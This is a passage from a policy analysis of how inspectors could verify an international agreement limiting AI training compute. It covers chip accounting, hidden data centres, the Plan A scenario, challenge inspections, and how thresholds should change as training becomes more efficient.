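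Electricity records alone also can't reliably identify a data centre. A data centre draws power steadily day and night, while most commercial buildings use less at night. But a steady load of 10 megawatts could also come from a factory or a cryptocurrency mine, and the United States has at least 137 such mines. At 100 kilowatts, the load of about 100 H100-equivalents, millions of commercial customers have similar loads. Sensors for vibration, noise or electromagnetic emissions can help inspectors confirm a suspicion, especially about an underground site, but someone has to place them nearby first.

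All this assumes that nobody is trying to hide the site. To hide it, an operator can generate its own power, dampen vibrations or put the chips underground. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that inspectors could not rule out hidden sites with 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, though concealing 100,000 would be difficult. A violator could also divide 200,000 chips among 100 smaller sites with 2,000 each, and satellites would probably miss most of them.

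### Plan A's estimate and its critics

In *Plan A*, a scenario the AI Futures Project published in July 2026, the United States and China agree in 2029 to slow the development of superintelligence. Inspectors from each country would track new chips from the factory and trace old ones through sales records. *Introducing Plan A* (2026), an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten by a writer who contributed to the plan, reports that the project expects states to find 98.5% of existing chips. The low end of the project's 80% interval for unmonitored capacity is reportedly 0.1% of the world total. If the world had 20 million H100-equivalents, the 1.5% that states failed to find would be 300,000, and 0.1% would be 20,000.

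The authors reason that most chips are in enormous sites that are hard to hide, and that the chip makers' customer records would lead inspectors to the rest. They also think a hidden project would progress slowly for lack of computing. In one branch of the scenario, it has about 500,000 H100-equivalents. The world has 200 million, half of which go to AI research and development, so the hidden project has a 200th of the computing available to open research. *Introducing Plan A* says a project with the missing 1.5% would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage.

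Under the plan, companies must publish all their AI research. Critics object that a hidden project could then copy every new method and would need less computing to catch up. In response, the plan favours progress from adding chips over progress from better methods. Its authors also argue that some advances, such as large collections of training environments, are hard to copy. They remain substantially uncertain about covert projects, however, and say that members of their team had different intuitions.

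The smuggling estimates are too uncertain to show whether China has hidden more than 1.5% of its chips. On Epoch's median figures, China has about 2 million H100-equivalents, so 1.5% would be 30,000, but the range for smuggled chips is more than 1.3 million wide. American sales records could not show that China had hidden no more than 30,000, so the United States would have to rely on evidence from inside China. Smugglers, dealers and buyers might provide it if both governments wanted the chips found, but the United States could not count on that if the Chinese government were itself hiding them.

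The unmonitored share also limits how much the rest of the regime can slow training. If 0.1% of the world's capacity is unmonitored, slowing training at monitored sites more than 1,000-fold brings little further benefit, because most training would by then happen on unmonitored chips. If the share is 4%, that threshold is about 25-fold.

### A ledger for the illustrative population

The ledger below adds up the four parts in a world with 20.2 million H100-equivalents.

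| Part of the residual | H100-equivalents | Share of stock | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Upper-tier error | 184,000 | 0.9% | A 1% accounting error on 18.4 million |
| Undetected misuse in the middle tier | 60,000 | 0.3% | Thirty hosts of average size |
| Lower tier | 400,000 | 2.0% | Every exempt operator |
| Chips that never entered | 200,000 | 1.0% | Production minus retirements and known holdings |
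| Total | 844,000 | 4.2% | |

Only the last two parts are estimates of real groups of chips. The figure for the upper tier is the most that the accounting could miss, and the amount actually missed may be zero. The figure for the middle tier is slightly below the 70,000 that inspectors could not rule out after 60 visits that found nothing. The total is therefore the capacity that inspectors cannot vouch for, and actual misuse is probably far smaller.

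Plan A's 1.5% is comparable only with the 1% for chips that never entered. A government that quoted that 1% as the whole residual would leave out three-quarters of it.

The total of 844,000 also depends heavily on its least certain inputs. An accounting error of 6% in the upper tier would raise it to about 1.8 million. With the poorer production and retirement figures, the missing chips alone could number 870,000, bringing the total to 1.5 million. Inspectors should publish a range for each part, because a single figure implies much more precision than they have.

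### Which part is cheapest to reduce

Monitoring effort can be measured in the unit introduced with the tier boundaries, the work needed to check one middle-tier host. The current regime takes 2,600 units. Suppose that doubling the work in the upper or middle tier would halve that tier's part of the residual, and that 1,000 units of searching for hidden chips would halve the number that remain hidden. These assumptions are guesses, particularly the last, since a search may find nothing.

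The choice also depends on how much of the residual a single actor could use. A government with half of the upper and middle tiers on its territory, for example, could direct 92,000 H100-equivalents of the upper-tier error and 30,000 in the middle tier. If it could also commandeer a tenth of the lower tier (40,000) and controlled half of the chips that never entered (100,000), its coordinated residual would be 262,000, or 31% of the total.

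| Measure | Extra work (units) | Total residual removed | Removed per unit | Government's share removed | Removed per unit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower the exemption from 1,000 chips to 100 | 1,000 | 237,500 | 238 | 18,750 | 19 |
| Double the accounting work in the upper tier | 2,000 | 92,000 | 46 | 46,000 | 23 |
| Double the checks in the middle tier | 600 | 30,000 | 50 | 15,000 | 25 |
| Search for hidden chips | 1,000 | 100,000 | 100 | 50,000 | 50 |

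The first row allows for the fact that 250,000 H100-equivalents move into the middle tier, where 5% of them might still escape detection.

Lowering the exemption is by far the cheapest way to reduce total unmonitored capacity, but the least efficient way to reduce the amount the government could use. An inspectorate that reported only the total would therefore be tempted to spend its money on small operators. Searching for hidden chips does the most to reduce the amount the government could use, and would remain at least as good as the alternatives unless it cost more than twice as much as assumed.

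### Testing the result against a significant violation

The regime passes only if the coordinated residual is too small for a significant violation, meaning the smallest breach that would defeat the agreement. At the training speed assumed earlier, a run of 10²⁷ operations needs about 320,000 H100-equivalents for 90 days. The government's 262,000 would not be enough, so the regime would pass if the agreement prohibited only runs of that size and inspectors could detect one within 90 days. If detection took a year, 79,000 would be enough for the same run, and the regime would fail. It would also fail if the limit were 10²⁶ operations, because a run of that size needs only 32,000 for 90 days.

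The chips could not all train together as efficiently as these comparisons assume, because the government's capacity would be spread among large providers, mid-sized hosts and thousands of small operators. At the 15% efficiency that Rahman's simulations gave for a run over 625 sites, 262,000 scattered chips would be equivalent to about 39,000 in one place, still more than 32,000. Inference would lose almost no efficiency from being spread out, and the government could run about 2.6 million copies of a model.

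Hidden chips are the hardest part of the problem. A government can choose where to put them, so it could keep them in a few well-connected halls. Even if inspectors eliminated the other three parts of the residual, the 100,000 hidden chips could finish a run of 10²⁶ operations in 29 days.

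## Responding to discrepancies and redrawing the tiers

A regime can pass its own test at the start and fail later. Inspectors may find a mismatch that nobody acts on, or better training methods may reduce the number of chips needed for a violation. The agreement therefore needs rules for following up mismatches and changing its thresholds.

### From a question to a referral

Suppose a middle-tier host declares 2,000 H100-equivalents, but its electricity bills suggest 2,900. Inspectors first ask for an explanation and order the host to keep its logs. When governments raise such questions with each other, the draft agreement by Scher and colleagues requires them to acknowledge a concern within 36 hours and answer it within five days, compared with ten days under the Chemical Weapons Convention. If the host can produce a repair bill for a faulty chiller that accounts for the extra electricity,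 inspectors close the inquiry.

If the answer is unconvincing, a different team visits at a few hours' notice to look for the 900 chips. If that team can't explain the mismatch either, the host moves temporarily into the upper tier, where inspectors account for everything it runs. This move should require only an unresolved mismatch, and it should lapse after perhaps six months unless inspectors find something new. A provider already in the upper tier can't be moved higher, so inspectors could require it to switch off the chips in question and let them confirm that the power is off. *The Closing Window* describes this kind of verified shutdown as a last resort for states that do not trust the monitoring.

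Suspicions about an undeclared site, or a room the host will not open, call for a challenge inspection. Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, a country must admit the inspectors within 24 hours, and officials may meanwhile search people and vehicles leaving the site. Finally, the inspectorate can refer the case to the governments, which can demand more monitoring, make the violator give up chips, or impose sanctions. The draft also permits cyber or military attacks on a site where someone is trying to build superintelligence, but only as a last resort.

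The steps for responding to a discrepancy have to fit within the time a violation takes. A training run of 10²⁴ operations takes about a month on 900 hidden chips but three days on 10,000, so a host with 10,000 would finish before its first answer was due. Inspectors therefore need the right to skip steps when a discrepancy is large.

### How sensitive the alarm should be

Suppose inspectors use electricity bills to estimate every quarter how many chips each of the 600 middle-tier hosts has. Cooling and workloads vary, so the errors for honest hosts follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 300 chips. One host is hiding 900 chips. Suppose also that documents clear four-fifths of the honest hosts that inspectors question, and that inspectors visit the rest.

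| Excess that triggers a question | Honest hosts questioned per year | Follow-up visits to honest hosts per year | Chance of missing the violator in a given quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 chips | 380 | 76 | 2% |
| 600 chips | 55 | 11 | 16% |
| 900 chips | 3 | Fewer than 1 | 50% |

The most sensitive setting would require more follow-up visits than the 60 random visits in the annual plan. The least sensitive setting would rarely trouble honest hosts, but it would miss the violator half the time. Even at the middle setting, about 94% of the hosts that inspectors question are innocent, so the first steps should involve no penalty or publicity.

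Better evidence can reduce both false alarms and missed violators. If inspectors had a second, equally accurate estimate with independent errors, perhaps from sales records, they could average the two and question any host with an excess above 450. They would then question about 41 honest hosts a year and miss the violator less than 2% of the time. An inspectorate with too many false alarms may do better to spend money on a second source of data than on more inspectors.

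### Challenge inspections that nobody requests

The Chemical Weapons Convention lets any member request a challenge inspection of any site in another member's territory. No member did so in the treaty's first 25 years. The United States repeatedly accused Iran of violating the treaty, and Cuba accused the United States of violating it at Guantánamo Bay, but neither accuser asked for an inspection.

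Syria was the most serious case. A week after a chemical attack in Douma on 7 April 2018, a US-led coalition bombed Syrian sites. *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2019) argues that the coalition should have requested a challenge inspection instead. The OPCW eventually acted through a special investigation team, which found reasonable grounds to believe that Syrian government forces had carried out several chemical attacks in March 2017. The finding came three years after those attacks. According to Arms Control Law's *Syria stands formally accused of violating the Chemical Weapons Convention*, it was the first time the organisation's staff had formally charged a member with using chemical weapons.

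Governments may be reluctant to request an inspection because the request could expose their intelligence sources, because a search that finds nothing would seem to clear the suspect, or because they fear a request in return. An AI agreement could avoid some of these problems by letting the inspectorate itself order inspections at declared hosts whenever a mismatch stays unresolved. Governments would then need to make accusations only about undeclared sites.

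The draft by Scher and colleagues makes challenge inspections harder to start than the chemical treaty does. An inspection under the chemical treaty goes ahead unless three-quarters of the 41-member Executive Council vote to stop it. The draft instead requires consensus from a council that initially consists of the United States and China, so either could block an inspection of its own territory. The council also needs consensus to decide whether a violation has occurred. The draft partly compensates by having both countries run their own intelligence efforts, and by letting a country act alone and face review afterwards. It would be safer to treat a veto of an inspection on one's own territory as a refusal of access, with the presumption of guilt that Baker and colleagues suggest.

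### Whether officials will act

Critics of Plan A object that monitoring only produces evidence. An official still has to decide whether a mismatch is a clerical error or part of a secret project, and may have strong reasons to prefer the innocent explanation. Plan A itself says it could fail if regulators defer too much to the companies they oversee.

*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, an essay on Plan A, makes a related criticism about governments. The plan deters cheating by putting each country in a position to destroy the other's computing capacity, but it has no agreed procedure for smaller disputes. In one episode of the scenario, Chinese regulators approve of a new line of research that American regulators want to ban, and the two presidents settle the matter through bargaining and threats by phone. According to the essay, governments probably would not expose their economies to destruction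 on those terms. It adds that nuclear deterrence works partly because radar can detect a missile launch, whereas the evidence of a dangerous AI project might be the opinion of experts who disagree.

One of Plan A's authors replied that the team had debated how much structure to impose. The author argued that a loose arrangement would still be a significant improvement over none, and offered to adopt a better procedure if someone proposed one. That answers the charge that the plan is worse than nothing, but it leaves the gap open. *The Closing Window* gives a different reason for optimism: leaders worried enough to restrain their own AI developers would probably also enforce the rules against others. This is plausible when they sign, but less so ten years later, when their successors may have other priorities.

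A more practical remedy is to leave less to officials' discretion. An unresolved mismatch can automatically trigger the question, the repeat visit and the temporary move to the upper tier, so that an official who wants to stop the process has to do so openly and give reasons. Regularly publishing unresolved cases, as Dean and Larsen propose for companies, would make inaction harder to hide, though neither measure can force a government to punish a major power.

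### Why the boundaries age

If better training methods cut the computing requirement to a third each year, a violation that needs 100,000 chips today will need about 33,000 in a year and 11,000 in two. That is close to 10,000 chips, below which satellites no longer reliably find a site.

Estimates of the rate vary a great deal:

- The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a 2024 study that found a two- to sixfold improvement each year.
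- *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) has a central estimate of sixfold, but its range runs from no improvement to fiftyfold.
- Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, an opinion piece, offers a best guess of tenfold, with an 80% interval of two- to fiftyfold. Unlike most estimates, this one includes the later stages of training.
- MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* estimates how quickly the computing needed to match an existing model falls.

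A commenter on the LessWrong version of the MIRI article attributes the article's high figure mainly to two models, Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3, whose developers used far more computing power than they needed, so later models could easily match them with less. This objection matters less for an agreement than for a study of scientific progress, because a violator that only wants to match an existing model could also do so with less computing power.

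The next table applies several rates to the illustrative regime. At present, a run of 10²⁵ operations takes 3,200 chips for 90 days, more than three times as many chips as any exempt host has. The last column shows how long it would be before an exempt host with just under 1,000 chips could train an equally capable model in 90 days.

| Annual fall in computing needed | Time for 100,000 chips to become 10,000 | Time for 3,200 chips to become 1,000 |
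|---|---|---|
| Twofold | 40 months | 20 months |
| Threefold | 25 months | 13 months |
| Sixfold | 15 months | 8 months |
| Tenfold | 12 months | 6 months |
| Sixtyfold | 7 months | 3 months |

Small violators may benefit less than these rates suggest. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes most of the progress between 2017 and 2023 to two changes whose benefits grow with the size of the training run. One was the switch to the transformer design that language models now use. According to Epoch AI, it made training about six times as efficient in small experiments and 26 times as efficient in runs 30 times larger. But the study extends its results to runs at least 100,000 times larger than its experiments, and it does not measure gains from better data.

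Better chips also make the capacity needed for a violation cheaper and let it fit into a smaller building, although the number of H100-equivalents required stays the same. Koopmanschap and Barten therefore expect any given threshold to become harder to enforce even if nobody lowers it.

### The falling price of running a model

In the Epoch AI report *The plunging price of thought*, Roodman (2026) found that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has fallen by 47% a quarter, or about 13-fold a year. This figure should not be used directly to set a training threshold, because it measures what users pay to run a model and part of the fall comes from cheaper hardware.

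A rough calculation can separate the two effects. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, say the price is falling six times as fast as the price of computing. If these are compound rates, the price of computing falls by a factor of about 1.5 each year. Dividing 13 by 1.5 leaves an eight- or ninefold fall, which reflects smaller models, better software and any change in sellers' profit margins.

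That remainder is more relevant to a limit on inference than the training estimates are. If it came entirely from tasks needing less computing, an exempt host with 1,000 chips could do next year what takes more than 8,000 today. The rate also depends heavily on the task. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites research in which the cost of solving problems fell about 25-fold a year on one mathematics test and threefold on another. If an agreement sets a separate limit for each restricted activity, those limits may have to be updated at different rates.

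### Ways to revise the thresholds

Treaties usually rely on fixed review dates. Members of the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty meet every five years and have never amended it. Scher and colleagues propose a conference every three years and say that even this may be too slow. If the computing needed for a violation falls threefold each year, it falls 27-fold between conferences. Such meetings are better suited to settling questions about institutions and membership than to setting numbers.

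An automatic formula could instead cut each threshold by two-thirds every year unless the parties agreed otherwise. Providers could plan for the cuts, and no government would have to propose one that hurt its own companies. But a fixed formula will probably have the wrong rate. If the true fall were tenfold a year, the thresholds would be 11 times too high after two years. If it were twofold a year, they would be less than half as high as needed, and inspectors would check many harmless hosts. In the illustrative population, two annual cuts would lower the 1,000-chip boundary to 111 chips. This would bring in most of the 1,000 operators just below the old boundary and increase the work by up to 38%.

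In the draft by Scher and colleagues, a technical body tests models trained within the limits, so it can see whether a given amount of computing now yields more capable models. Its Director-General can change the training limits or the 16-chip exemption immediately if waiting would create a security risk. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) explains that such a change lasts up to 30 days unless the Executive Council approves it.

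Scher and colleagues argue that requiring consensus protects the agreement from pressure to weaken it. But it also makes tightening harder, because one government can restore the old, looser threshold after 30 days by withholding its approval. Thirty days is short compared with the 120 days the draft gives countries to find and consolidate their chips when the agreement begins. It would be better to keep an emergency cut in force until both governments voted to reverse it, though they might then be less willing to give anyone the power to make such cuts.

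The three methods can work together. A formula with a cautious rate could lower the thresholds each year, the technical body could speed up or suspend the cuts, and the review conference could decide whether the formula still made sense. Waiting for clear proof that a threshold is too high would be risky, because *The Closing Window* warns that governments may recognise a point of no return only after passing it.

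### Signs that the tiers are failing

Operators may cluster just below a threshold, as firms did in Spain. Suppose inspectors expect 50 operators with 800–1,000 chips, but sales records show 83. Chance would usually explain a difference of about seven, so an excess of 33 strongly suggests that operators are splitting or under-reporting their capacity. Inspectors should repeat this comparison whenever a threshold changes, because the cluster will move with it.

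Growth in the lower tier's capacity is another sign, even if its share of world capacity stays constant. If the tier kept its 2% share while world capacity grew 3.3-fold in a year, it would grow from 400,000 H100-equivalents to 1.3 million. A government that could commandeer a tenth of the tier would then have 130,000 instead of 40,000.

A widening gap between chips produced and chips declared may mean that more are escaping the regime, but the total is a slow indicator. With the better records assumed earlier, inspectors estimate that 200,000 chips are missing, give or take 67,000. If the errors in successive years were independent, the estimate would have to rise by about 190,000 before inspectors could be confident that the gap had widened. Chips made since tracking began give a much earlier warning, because factories record their serial numbers and inspectors should be able to account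 for nearly all of them. A few thousand missing from one year's production would justify an investigation.
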